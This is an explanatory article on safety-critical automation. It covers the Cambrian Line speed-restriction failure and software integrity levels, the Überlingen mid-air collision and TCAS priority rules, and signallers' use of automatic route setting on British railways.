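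The first three drivers to use the affected line the next morning reported nothing. At about 10:02, the fourth train travelled at about 80 km/h (50 mph) through a 30 km/h (19 mph) restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber. Its driver then reported a fault with the information on the cab display. Drivers had to read about temporary restrictions in a weekly notice, so the earlier three could also have noticed the fault. RAIB suggests that staff rely so heavily on the speeds shown in the cab that the display may override their memory of the notice, which would be a form of automation bias.

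A technician investigated the driver's report and found that no train was receiving temporary restrictions. Restarting the radio block centre and the GEST server did not help. Staff eventually deleted GEST's stored data, re-entered every restriction by hand and sent out a test train at reduced speed. Normal operation resumed at 15:50.

### One program thread behind the upload and the check

GEST's software consisted of several threads, parts of a program that run side by side. The "Operation thread" passed restrictions to the radio block centre. It also compared the restrictions the centre reported back with those the signallers had entered, and the result determined the colour of the flags on the display.

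Engineers reproduced the failure on a replica by stopping the Operation thread. GEST then sent no restrictions after a restart, and the display kept showing old data because it received updates only when something changed. Neighbouring threads still exchanged messages with the display and the radio block centre every half second, so the alarms on those links did not sound, and no alarm monitored the Operation thread. The frozen alarm program in Ohio in 2003 had misled operators in much the same way.

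A corrupted database entry probably stopped the thread. GEST stored the location of each restriction in two formats under a shared identity, and the thread stopped if it could not match the two. An error message would have appeared briefly in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. RAIB could not confirm the cause because the repair work had erased the database and overwritten the event log. Neither Network Rail, which owns the line, nor the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had told staff which data to save. Hitachi STS, Ansaldo's successor, had to reverse-engineer the software because so little of the original design record survived.

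The designers built the radio block centre to SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, but GEST only to SIL 2, and added the signallers' check to make up the difference. If GEST failed to send restrictions once in a million hours, and signallers overlooked a missing restriction once in a hundred checks, both failures would occur together only once in 100 million hours, provided they were independent. But the same stopped thread prevented GEST from sending the restrictions and left the old ones on the display, so no signaller could have detected the failure by making the required check.

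### How the fault passed every review

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. European railway standards distinguish safety cases for a reusable product, for a type of application and for a particular installation. GEST had no product safety case. Ansaldo STS said this was because SNCF, the French national railway, which was the client for a related version, had not required one. The Cambrian safety case relied instead on the French project's documents and an analysis of the differences between the two versions.

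On the French line, track maintenance staff managed temporary restrictions from a separate location, so signallers would have needed their help after every restart. To avoid this, the designers then changed the radio block centre to store the restrictions in permanent memory, which also happened to remove the danger that later appeared in Wales. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change to the Cambrian system but considered the signallers' check sufficient.

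Reviewers came close to finding the problem. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, commented that GEST had not been fully assessed and put the comment in its most serious category. It closed the comment after receiving SNCF's review of an earlier stage of the French design. The project's hazard log also required the display to match the data in the radio block centre at all times, but the relevant test did not cover a stopped thread.

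There was no written requirement for the display to have its own data path. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and RAIB thinks the team in Spain that wrote the program was probably unaware of this need. Network Rail reviewed the documents but missed the omission and, in RAIB's view, probably lacked the experience to examine them rigorously enough.

RAIB recommended a procedure for saving fault data and a technical solution that met SIL 4. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), followed up both recommendations in letters. ORR (2021) listed the data procedure as implemented. More than six years after the incident, Stewart (2024) listed the technical recommendation as closed.

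### What the safety integrity levels require

A tolerable hazard rate is the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous failure, usually given per hour of operation. SIL 4 covers rates from one failure in a billion hours (10<sup>-9</sup> per hour) up to, but not including, one in 100 million hours (10<sup>-8</sup>). Each lower level allows ten times as many failures, so the limit for SIL 1 is one in 100,000 hours (10<sup>-5</sup>).

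The specification for the Cambrian train control system allowed system failures to make a train exceed its safe speed or distance at most 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> times per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have about one such failure every 100 years.

These rates are easier to interpret for hardware, which wears out and breaks at random, than for software. A software fault is a mistake that is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019) calls the relationship between SIL and failure rate "equivocal". The standards treat the frequency of failures caused by such mistakes as unquantifiable, yet include tables that match each SIL to a rate. In practice, the tolerable rate determines the SIL, which determines the development methods engineers must use. A SIL 4 rating for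 software therefore describes how people developed and checked it rather than giving a measured failure rate.

Three European standards cover most of this work.

| Subject | Edition used for the Cambrian project | Newer edition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and safety requirements | EN 50126-1:1999 | EN 50126-1 and EN 50126-2:2017 |
| Software development | EN 50128:2001 | EN 50716:2023 |
| Safety cases and approval of electronic signalling | EN 50129:2003 | EN 50129:2018, with a 2026 revision |

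The standards body CENELEC publishes all three. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the current software standard, replaced the 2011 edition of EN 50128 and set 30 October 2026 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards. The formal vote on the revision of EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), ended in March 2026, with publication scheduled for 14 May.

### Why testing cannot prove SIL 4

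Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of *λ* times per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*<sup>-λT</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *λ*, the test must be long enough that a program with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

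For a rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, *T* is about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours, or roughly 340,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens the calendar time, as the table shows.

| Rate to be shown, per hour | Meaning | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | Upper limit of SIL 1 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | Upper limit of SIL 2 | 340 years | 4 months |
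| 10<sup>-7</sup> | Upper limit of SIL 3 | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10<sup>-8</sup> | Upper limit of SIL 4 | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | Lower limit of SIL 4 | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These times apply only if there are no failures and the test conditions match real use. If engineers change the program, they can no longer simply count the earlier hours. The alarm software that failed in 2003 had run for more than three million hours without the error occurring. By this formula, that record supports only a claim of less than one failure per million hours.

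In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered two ways to avoid such long tests. The first was to record how reliability improves as programmers fix errors and then extrapolate the trend. They applied this method to data from six programs, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last error that had to be fixed to meet this target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

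The second way was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority result. Suppose three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. The majority will be wrong about once in 100 million hours if the failures are independent, but could be wrong as often as once in 100 hours if they tend to coincide. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli conclude that an experiment can disprove independence in fairly unreliable software but can never confirm it in software as reliable as safety systems need, because coincident failures would be too rare to observe.

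They make an exception for a system that receives an input only once a day and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second. Such a system would need little more than a year of testing. GEST's response to a restart was also a rare event that engineers could have rehearsed many times, but they would have found the fault only if someone had thought to corrupt the database or stop the thread.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through what an observer may reasonably believe. If someone with no prior opinion has seen a program run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is:

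$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. An observer could be confident of a failure rate near 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour after a practicable test only if they were almost as confident before it, so most of that confidence would have to come from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other kinds of evidence, such as good development practice, could justify that much confidence.

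Neither paper rules out software this reliable. A program may contain no dangerous faults, but testing cannot establish this to the required level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Design rules, formal proof and diverse channels

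Engineers instead combine several kinds of evidence, each addressing different mistakes. Design rules keep programs simple enough to check. Developers trace every requirement to the code and a test, and people outside the development team review the results. Defensive programming makes software check its data and respond safely to errors. GEST's Operation thread had no effective protection of this kind against a corrupted database.

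Formal proof uses mathematics to cover every case that a model allows, including those that nobody has tested. For an interlocking, engineers can write the rule "two conflicting routes are never locked at the same time" in logic and prove that no sequence of inputs breaks it. The proof can still miss a fault if the rule or the model is wrong. An attempt to prove that GEST's display always matched the radio block centre would have exposed the fault if the model allowed a thread to stop, but might well have succeeded if the model assumed that every thread kept running.

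Diverse channels are two or more separate systems that perform or check the same task. A railway can make particularly safe use of them by stopping trains whenever two channels disagree. This protects against any fault that affects only one channel, although Butler and Finelli's argument implies that nobody can reliably quantify the benefit. Engineers can still look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, specification or data path. RAIB found that either a separate path to the display or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the loss of the restrictions on the Cambrian lines.

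CENELEC's software standard highly recommends formal proof and diverse programming at SIL 3 and 4, but developers can comply without using either. They may combine static analysis (examining code without running it) with testing instead of formal proof, and use error-detecting codes with other measures instead of diverse programming. According to the standard, developers cannot prove a fairly complex safety program free of faults, especially faults made when specifying and designing it.

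### Why learned models fit these methods badly

Training sets the numbers that determine how a learned model, such as a neural network, behaves, and engineers usually cannot point to the part that carries out a particular safety requirement. Test coverage is also a less useful measure. Testers of conventional software can check that they have tried every branch in the code, but many neural networks perform the same sequence of calculations for every input. A single test may run all of the code and show almost nothing about how the model will respond to another input. Retraining can change the model's response to any input, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

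Engineers can manage some of these problems. They can stop a model from learning after approval, make it always give the same output for the same input, and prove limited properties of small networks. But they often cannot write a complete specification for tasks that suit machine learning, such as recognising a person on the track in a camera image, so they have little to verify the model against.

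CENELEC's 2023 standard rates AI and machine learning as "not recommended" in software architecture at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Developers may still use these techniques but must justify their choice. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment, would clarify this rating without relaxing it, on the grounds that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical systems are still at an early stage. The amendment would also give examples of AI in functions that are not critical to safety and explain that the restriction does not strictly apply to support tools. CENELEC circulated the draft for comment in April 2026 and has scheduled publication for April 2027.

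The treatment of support tools could matter in practice because an AI tool might suggest test cases or write a formal proof for an interlocking. People can review the tests, and a conventional program can check every step of the proof, so the railway would not have to trust the AI directly. The amendment would still not provide a method for certifying a learned model that itself performs a safety function.

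*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside the railways, takes a similar position on generative AI. It argues that prompts and penalties cannot guarantee that a model obeys hard limits. If a separate program checks the model's output, the model only makes proposals, and other rules must govern what happens to them. The paper also suggests building constraints into the way models generate answers. It is conceptual, so it does not show that such a model could meet a railway safety target.

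### Keeping AI outside the safety layer

The usual solution is to let AI propose actions while conventional equipment checks whether they are safe. CENELEC's software standard recommends a related technique called a safety bag, in which an independent monitor prevents the main program from doing anything dangerous. On a railway, an AI assistant could suggest the order of trains and request routes, and the interlocking would block any route that conflicted with another. The assistant could be wrong once a day without making a collision more likely, if the interlocking covered every dangerous action it could request. Engineers would then need to demonstrate SIL 4 only for the interlocking, which is far simpler than a program that plans traffic for a whole region.

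The Cambrian failure shows how this separation can break down. The radio block centre let a train run at 80 km/h because a less reliable system had failed to supply it with the lower limit. The centre itself did not malfunction. An AI program that maintained speed restrictions or track data could cause the same kind of failure without ever controlling a train. Engineers therefore have to consider the source of safety data when they decide what belongs in the safety layer. A person who is supposed to check that data needs information that does not come from the same program.

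The separation also offers less protection when the safety equipment is out of service. If a signaller has to authorise a train to pass a red signal, wrong advice from an AI assistant about whether the line is clear could contribute directly to a collision.

Grids and airspace have no close equivalent of the interlocking, so an AI assistant's bad proposal can take effect as soon as an operator accepts it. Protection relays, for example, do not generally stop a switching change that leaves the grid unable to withstand the next fault. Control rooms can simulate a proposal before acting on it, but the simulation depends on accurate grid data.

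## The Überlingen collision: when a machine and a controller disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working collision avoidance system, TCAS, which instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. A controller in Zurich, who did not know about these instructions, told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

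### One controller at two workstations

Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, managed this part of German airspace from Zurich. Two controllers were on duty, but one went to rest at about 21:15 (times here are in UTC, two hours behind local time). Managers had tolerated this unofficial practice on quiet nights for years. The remaining controller was in charge of the whole Zurich airspace, with an assistant who was not qualified to direct aircraft.

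Technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors in the computer system that night. They switched the radar to a fallback mode, which removed the visual conflict alert from the controllers' screens. A written notice announced the work but did not explain this effect, and neither controller had read it. The controller knew the fallback mode raised the minimum separation from 5 to 7 nautical miles, but did not realise the visual alert was missing.

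The technicians also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup system had a fault. The controller tried seven times to phone the airport at Friedrichshafen about a delayed Airbus. To direct the Airbus, the controller had to move back and forth between one workstation and a second, which had its own radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale. A system manager and a technical expert were in the control room and could have helped, but nobody had told the controller what they were there to do.

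At 21:30:11 the Tupolev's crew reported being at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had reached the same height 21 seconds earlier, about 64 nautical miles away on a crossing path, and the controller did not notice the conflict. The BFU calculates that a normal descent would have preserved the required separation if the controller had ordered it by 21:33:49. The controller gave the order a minute after that. The visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for the controller to meet the deadline. An audible alert sounded only once, at 21:35:00, and nobody in the room heard it.

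Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received a conflict alert on their own system at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through. Their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before intervening. The main telephone system was working again by 21:34:37, but nobody told the Zurich controller, who did not answer the last calls.

### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

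TCAS estimates the time to closest approach roughly by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, the thresholds are 48 seconds for a traffic advisory, which only alerts the crew, and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory, which instructs them to change or limit their vertical speed. When the resolution advisories sounded over Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots:

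$$T\approx\frac{7.11\ \text{nautical miles}}{710\ \text{nautical miles per hour}}\times 3600\approx 36\ \text{seconds}$$

When the two TCAS computers coordinate their advisories, they avoid crossing the flight paths if possible, so the lower aircraft normally descends and the higher one climbs. The Boeing was only about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, but because of that difference the Boeing received the advisory to descend and the Tupolev received the advisory to climb.

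A simplified example shows how much depends on both crews obeying their advisories. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, 35 seconds from meeting. Each crew takes 5 seconds to react, then one climbs and the other descends at 1,500 feet per minute, the standard rate for a first advisory. In the remaining 30 seconds each moves 750 feet, so they pass 1,500 feet apart. If one crew stays level, the gap is 750 feet. If that crew instead moves in the same direction as the other aircraft at the same rate, it cancels the other crew's manoeuvre and there is no gap.

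### The last fifty seconds

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: climb. The pilot is already starting to descend | TCAS: descend. The pilot begins within about two seconds | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:35:03 | Crew acknowledge the repeated order | | Repeats the order to descend |
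| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: increase descent | |
| 21:35:13 | Crew look for traffic on the wrong side | | Says the other aircraft is to the right; it is to the left |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" | Does not hear the report while dealing with the Airbus |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: increase climb | | Radar screen first shows the Boeing's descent clearly |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

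The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", and the controller's second order seemed to settle the matter. Eight seconds before the collision, the copilot again mentioned the instruction to climb, but nobody discussed it further. The crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for well over a minute and had seen its lights, but at night they could not judge its height or path by eye.

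Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7, which could reverse its instructions during an encounter. To stop it from reversing too often and losing pilots' trust, its designers had set strict conditions. One was that the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at similar rates and did not meet the conditions. When the Boeing's crew followed the instruction to descend faster, they reduced the small height difference between the aircraft. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later simulated the encounter with a modified version of TCAS that engineers had developed before the accident. This version issued a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

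### Conflicting rules and an earlier warning from Japan

The BFU names the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS advisory as immediate causes of the collision. It also blames the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The most important rules came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards.

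| Document | Position on TCAS advisories in July 2002 |
|---|---|
| ICAO rules of the air | Pilots remain responsible for the action that will best avert a collision |
| ICAO procedures for pilots | Advisories assist pilots, who keep full authority to choose their response |
| ICAO technical standard | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with a clearance, except in an emergency |
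| Tupolev flight manual | Following air traffic control is among the most important protections, but pilots must not manoeuvre against an advisory |
| Guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities | Pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction |

The last document addressed the Tupolev crew's dilemma directly, but it had no legal force for either airline. The crew broke a clear prohibition in their own manual, but the same manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions and listed the response to a climb advisory as a "recommendation". The Tupolev pilots had learned about TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, but not in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had trained in a simulator, but not for an advisory that contradicted a controller.

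The same problem had led to a near miss in Japan seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and gave a Boeing 747 the instruction to descend that was meant for a DC-10. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They missed each other by about 135 metres after the 747's crew manoeuvred violently, injuring 100 people.

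After investigating a near miss, Japan's accident investigators asked ICAO to make clear that TCAS advisories always take precedence over controllers' instructions. Their report appeared in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision. A clear international rule after the near miss might have prevented the collision, although airlines would still have had to change their manuals and training in time.

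### The priority rule and later equipment

ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings of a stall or of approaching terrain still take priority.

Manufacturers also improved the reversal logic in TCAS version 7.1, which the European Union required on existing airliners from December 2015. Airbus developed an autopilot function that flies the advisory and introduced it on the A380 in 2009. It removes the delay while pilots react and produces the vertical speed the advisory requires, but pilots can still disconnect it. The function might not have saved the Tupolev, whose pilot switched off the autopilot's height control and pushed the nose down in the same second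 the advisory sounded.

Since the new rule took effect, radar monitoring in the United States and Europe has continued to find pilots who respond to advisories late or too weakly, and some who manoeuvre in the wrong direction. These cases do not always bring aircraft close to collision, because many advisories occur when the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. But the other crew cannot know this, and TCAS selects their manoeuvre on the assumption that both crews will comply.

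Controllers need to know about an advisory too. In 2002, ICAO's procedures already prohibited them from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported an advisory. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, because one pilot was away from his seat when it sounded and the controller and the Tupolev's crew were then using the radio frequency. TCAS equipment could send advisories to the ground automatically, but no one had activated this function.

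Some control centres now show advisories on controllers' screens. Such a display might have stopped the Zurich controller from repeating the order to descend, but only if the information had arrived and the controller had noticed it within seven seconds. The radar picture in Zurich updated every twelve seconds, so a display that updated with the radar could easily have been too late.

### Should the human or the machine have priority?

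People have good reasons to want the final decision. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and a wrong height reading can lead to a wrong advisory. An aircraft carries only one TCAS unit and could fly for up to ten days with that unit out of order. A controller may know about other traffic and can tell aircraft to turn as well as climb or descend, while TCAS commands only climbs and descents. Pilots are responsible for the safety of their aircraft, which is a reason to let them reject an instruction they believe is dangerous. ICAO's earlier wording about the pilot's best judgement reflected this view.

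However, this argument is weak in the last half minute before a possible collision. TCAS recalculates the danger every second, while the Zurich controller's radar picture was up to twelve seconds old. The Tupolev's crew could see the other aircraft but could not work out a safe manoeuvre by sight. The BFU concludes that a pilot at this stage has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. A controller's mistake may also have caused the advisory, as in Japan, and giving the controller priority would then override TCAS just when the crew needed it.

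Letting crews decide case by case is the most dangerous arrangement, because TCAS relies on two crews making complementary choices without talking to each other. A fixed rule that crews obey the controller over TCAS would at least have kept the Boeing level over Überlingen. Giving TCAS priority is the better rule because it still works when the controller has made a mistake or is looking at another screen.

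Under this rule, TCAS has authority only over vertical movement, and only for less than a minute after normal separation has begun to fail. The rule gives little support for letting software overrule a dispatcher on the order of trains or a grid operator on a switching plan. Those decisions usually allow minutes for checking, and they don't depend on two crews carrying out coordinated instructions at the same time.

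A priority rule also works better when each party can see what the others have been told to do. The Tupolev's TCAS computer had received the Boeing's instruction to descend, which investigators later recovered from its memory, but the crew's display showed only the Boeing's position, its relative height and whether it was climbing or descending. The Boeing's captain was on the same radio frequency as the Tupolev and could have heard the controller order it to descend, but his own advisory sounded during the last second of that order and took his attention. Designers therefore have to present such information so that a busy person can understand it in the few seconds left.

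### The convictions in Switzerland and Japan

The BFU found that Skyguide's management had not ensured continuous staffing at night and had tolerated the practice of leaving one controller to work alone. The company's risk managers did not know about the maintenance work, so they never assessed its dangers. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

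In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. A Swiss court sentenced him to eight years in prison, but a later ruling reduced the sentence, and he was free by the end of 2007.

In September 2007, a district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. In a separate case in 2006, a court in Konstanz had held the German state liable to the Tupolev's airline because Germany had no valid legal basis for handing control of its airspace to a Swiss company. Germany appealed, and the parties settled before a higher court ruled.

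Japanese courts eventually held the controllers responsible for the 2001 near miss. The Tokyo District Court acquitted the trainee and the supervisor in 2006, finding that the trainee could not have foreseen the accident. An appeal court convicted both in 2008 and gave them suspended sentences of 12 and 18 months, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010. Police had also investigated the 747's captain for following the controller instead of TCAS, but prosecutors charged only the two controllers.

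## Railway signallers and automatic route setting

In many British control centres, automatic route setting (ARS) requests most routes from the interlocking. It also predicts where trains will conflict and decides which should go first, while the signaller supervises and can step in at any time. ARS was first used at Liverpool Street in London in the late 1980s and is still spreading. When Network Rail and its suppliers brought it to the Three Bridges control centre in December 2022, a Network Rail director said it would improve train performance and reduce signallers' workload and errors, according to Railway Gazette.

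Studies of signallers largely support these expectations for normal running. There is much less evidence about how well signallers recover when ARS fails, or whether they lose skill by relying on it.

### How ARS decides which train goes first

The ARS decision rule is not widely understood, even inside the industry. In the doctoral thesis *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, Balfe (2010) modelled the rule but found that nobody at Network Rail knew enough to confirm the model. The engineers who had designed ARS eventually confirmed it.

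When a train enters the area, ARS looks up its timetable and lists the routes it will need. It then identifies every other train that will cross its path or use the same track. ARS tries to keep two green signals ahead of each train. Every 10 seconds it checks whether any train needs a route and, if one does, compares that train with each conflicting train in turn. It estimates the delay from letting either go first and weights that delay by factors such as the class of train and how late it already is.

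Suppose train A needs a route that conflicts with train B. Let *d<sub>B</sub>* be the minutes B would lose if A went first, *d<sub>A</sub>* the minutes A would lose if B went first, and *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* the weights of the two trains. In simplified form, ARS requests A's route only if

$$w_B\,d_B<w_A\,d_A$$

and A also wins the same comparison with every other conflicting train. For example, an express with a weight of 3 and a freight train with a weight of 1 approach a junction. If the express goes first, the freight train loses 4 minutes, a weighted delay of 4. If the freight train goes first, the express loses 2 minutes, a weighted delay of 6. ARS therefore favours the express. But if the express slows down and would now lose only 1 minute by waiting, its weighted delay falls to 3 and the freight train goes first.

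Engineers have disagreed about how capable ARS is. Modern Railways' *Meanwhile, should we rename ARS?* describes a fierce dispute in 2013, when a past president of the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers wrote that ARS could do little more than set routes by the timetable. Balfe's account shows that ARS attempts more than that, but the signallers Balfe interviewed did not think it did this very well.

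### Why its choices are hard to predict

ARS makes no decision until a train needs a route, so it has no plan to show the signaller. Signallers can ask it why a train is waiting, but the answer reflects only the latest calculation. One signaller described a case in which ARS reported that a freight train was waiting for another train, then set the freight train's route 30 seconds later.

The weights also differ between junctions because engineers set them separately for each location. Changing them requires expensive testing, so old settings tend to stay in use. In 2010 ARS still did not account for a newer performance measure that penalised trains arriving five or more minutes late. A signaller trying to meet that target could therefore make a different decision from ARS based on the same information.

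During disruption, the signaller and automatic route setting (ARS) usually don't have the same information. A signaller learns by telephone that a train has broken down, but ARS may keep giving that train priority and hold others at red signals behind it. It also gets no information about many track faults. So signallers called it "deaf and dumb", and most switched it off in the area around a serious problem. Several still valued it for keeping trains moving elsewhere.

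These complaints come from Balfe's interviews with eight signallers and two former signallers, together with eight video-recorded interviews from 1999. The sample is small. One signaller, at a centre where ARS followed the timetable without trying to resolve conflicts, instead found it very predictable. A simpler system may therefore be easier to work with, although it leaves more decisions to the signaller.

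Dutch signallers can also control their automation by changing the timetable during disruption, and the software then sets routes according to the new plan. *Increase Safety in Regional Networks* (2025) describes a newer European proposal in which software at each set of points would instead resolve conflicts locally and communicate with the software at neighbouring points where necessary. Signallers would probably still need a way to see the combined effect of these local decisions.

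### Workload and performance in a simulator

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three levels of automation in an experiment with six experienced signallers from a London control centre. In the manual condition, the signallers set every route themselves. In the middle condition, they used "auto-routes", which send every arriving train along a fixed path until the signaller cancels them. In the third, they used automatic route setting (ARS).

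Each signaller worked the same half-hour scenario under all three conditions, in an order that varied between signallers. After 15 minutes the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. Signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored performance against the timetable.

| Average result | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, normal running | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
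| Workload, platform closed | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Performance over the whole run | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Standard deviation of performance | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Routes set by the signaller | 254 | 81 | 31 |

Signallers had the lowest workload with ARS in both phases, and their performance was most consistent with it. This workload advantage narrowed after the platform closed, because workload rose by 1.9 points with ARS and by just over one point in the other two conditions. The researchers suggest that ARS may be "clumsy automation", meaning automation that helps most when people need it least. Even so, signallers found the disruption easier with ARS than without it.

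The case for ARS over auto-routes is weaker. Signallers performed clearly better with either system than with manual working, but the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers scored higher with auto-routes. Auto-routes, though much simpler than ARS, therefore delivered most of the improvement in performance.

The experiment left out some of the hardest parts of real disruption. The researchers deliberately kept telephone calls to a minimum, and 15 minutes is too short for delays to spread far. The simulator gave only one performance score for the whole run, so the score doesn't show how well signallers performed after the platform closed.

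### How signallers watch and restrain ARS

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports the field study, in which a researcher sat beside signallers and every five seconds recorded what they were doing. The study observed 21 signallers in 24 sessions, at eight workstations in four control centres. Each session lasted 90 minutes and covered the start of the evening peak. The observations already appear in the 2010 thesis, so they describe ARS as it was then.

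| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |
| Not signalling | 22% | 4–66% |

An average intervention took about eight seconds, so 9% of the time is roughly one intervention every minute and a half. Nobody left the workstation unattended for as long as three minutes. These signallers were still involved in the work, even though ARS set most of the routes.

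Signallers at the same workstation behaved very differently, even with nearly identical traffic. Sometimes they sat forward and watched the screens closely, usually around the time of an intervention, and sometimes they sat back and monitored them in a more relaxed way. Balfe and colleagues suggest that sitting back is a sensible way to save effort. Posture is only indirect evidence of attention, but signallers often intervened straight after a relaxed spell, so they were still taking in information.

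Signallers preferred to restrain ARS with a safety device called a reminder. On old lever frames, this was a metal collar that stopped a signaller from pulling a lever by mistake, for example while people were working on the track. On a screen, a reminder placed on a signal prevents ARS from setting any route to or from it. Signallers use it to hold one train back until another has passed. In the simulator, they applied an average of 27 reminders per run with ARS, compared with four when working manually, although both conditions included the same platform closure.

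This habit worried some of the people Balfe interviewed. "We are conditioning people to remove collars," one signaller said. Someone who routinely clears reminders to keep trains moving might eventually clear one that protects a track worker. Balfe proposed a separate control for holding ARS back, with a different name and appearance.

Signallers also had a reason not to intervene, because the railway attributes each delay to whoever caused it. One signaller preferred to let ARS make a "stupid move" rather than stop it and risk being blamed for the delay. Most of the others considered themselves responsible for the trains whatever ARS did.

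### Understanding and trust

After each session in the field study, signallers rated 19 statements about ARS from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They agreed that it performed well in normal conditions (4.6 on average) and disagreed that it did so in disturbed ones (1.7). "I trust ARS" scored 2.9, close to neutral. Many signallers said they trusted the interlocking completely, which may explain why they were willing to use ARS without fully trusting it.

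The researchers then compared signallers who intervened a lot with those who intervened little on the same workstation. Those who intervened less reported better understanding of how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. The groups' ratings of its competence did not differ, which was unexpected because laboratory studies had found competence to be the strongest influence on trust. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more in real control rooms, where operators are well trained and the equipment rarely breaks down.

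This conclusion is plausible but rests on little data, as the main comparison involved 13 people. The study tested 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour, making 57 tests, of which about three would look significant by chance. It found nine significant results, so chance probably does not explain them all, but any single result could be a fluke. The direction of cause is also unclear, since leaving ARS alone may lead people to feel that they understand it.

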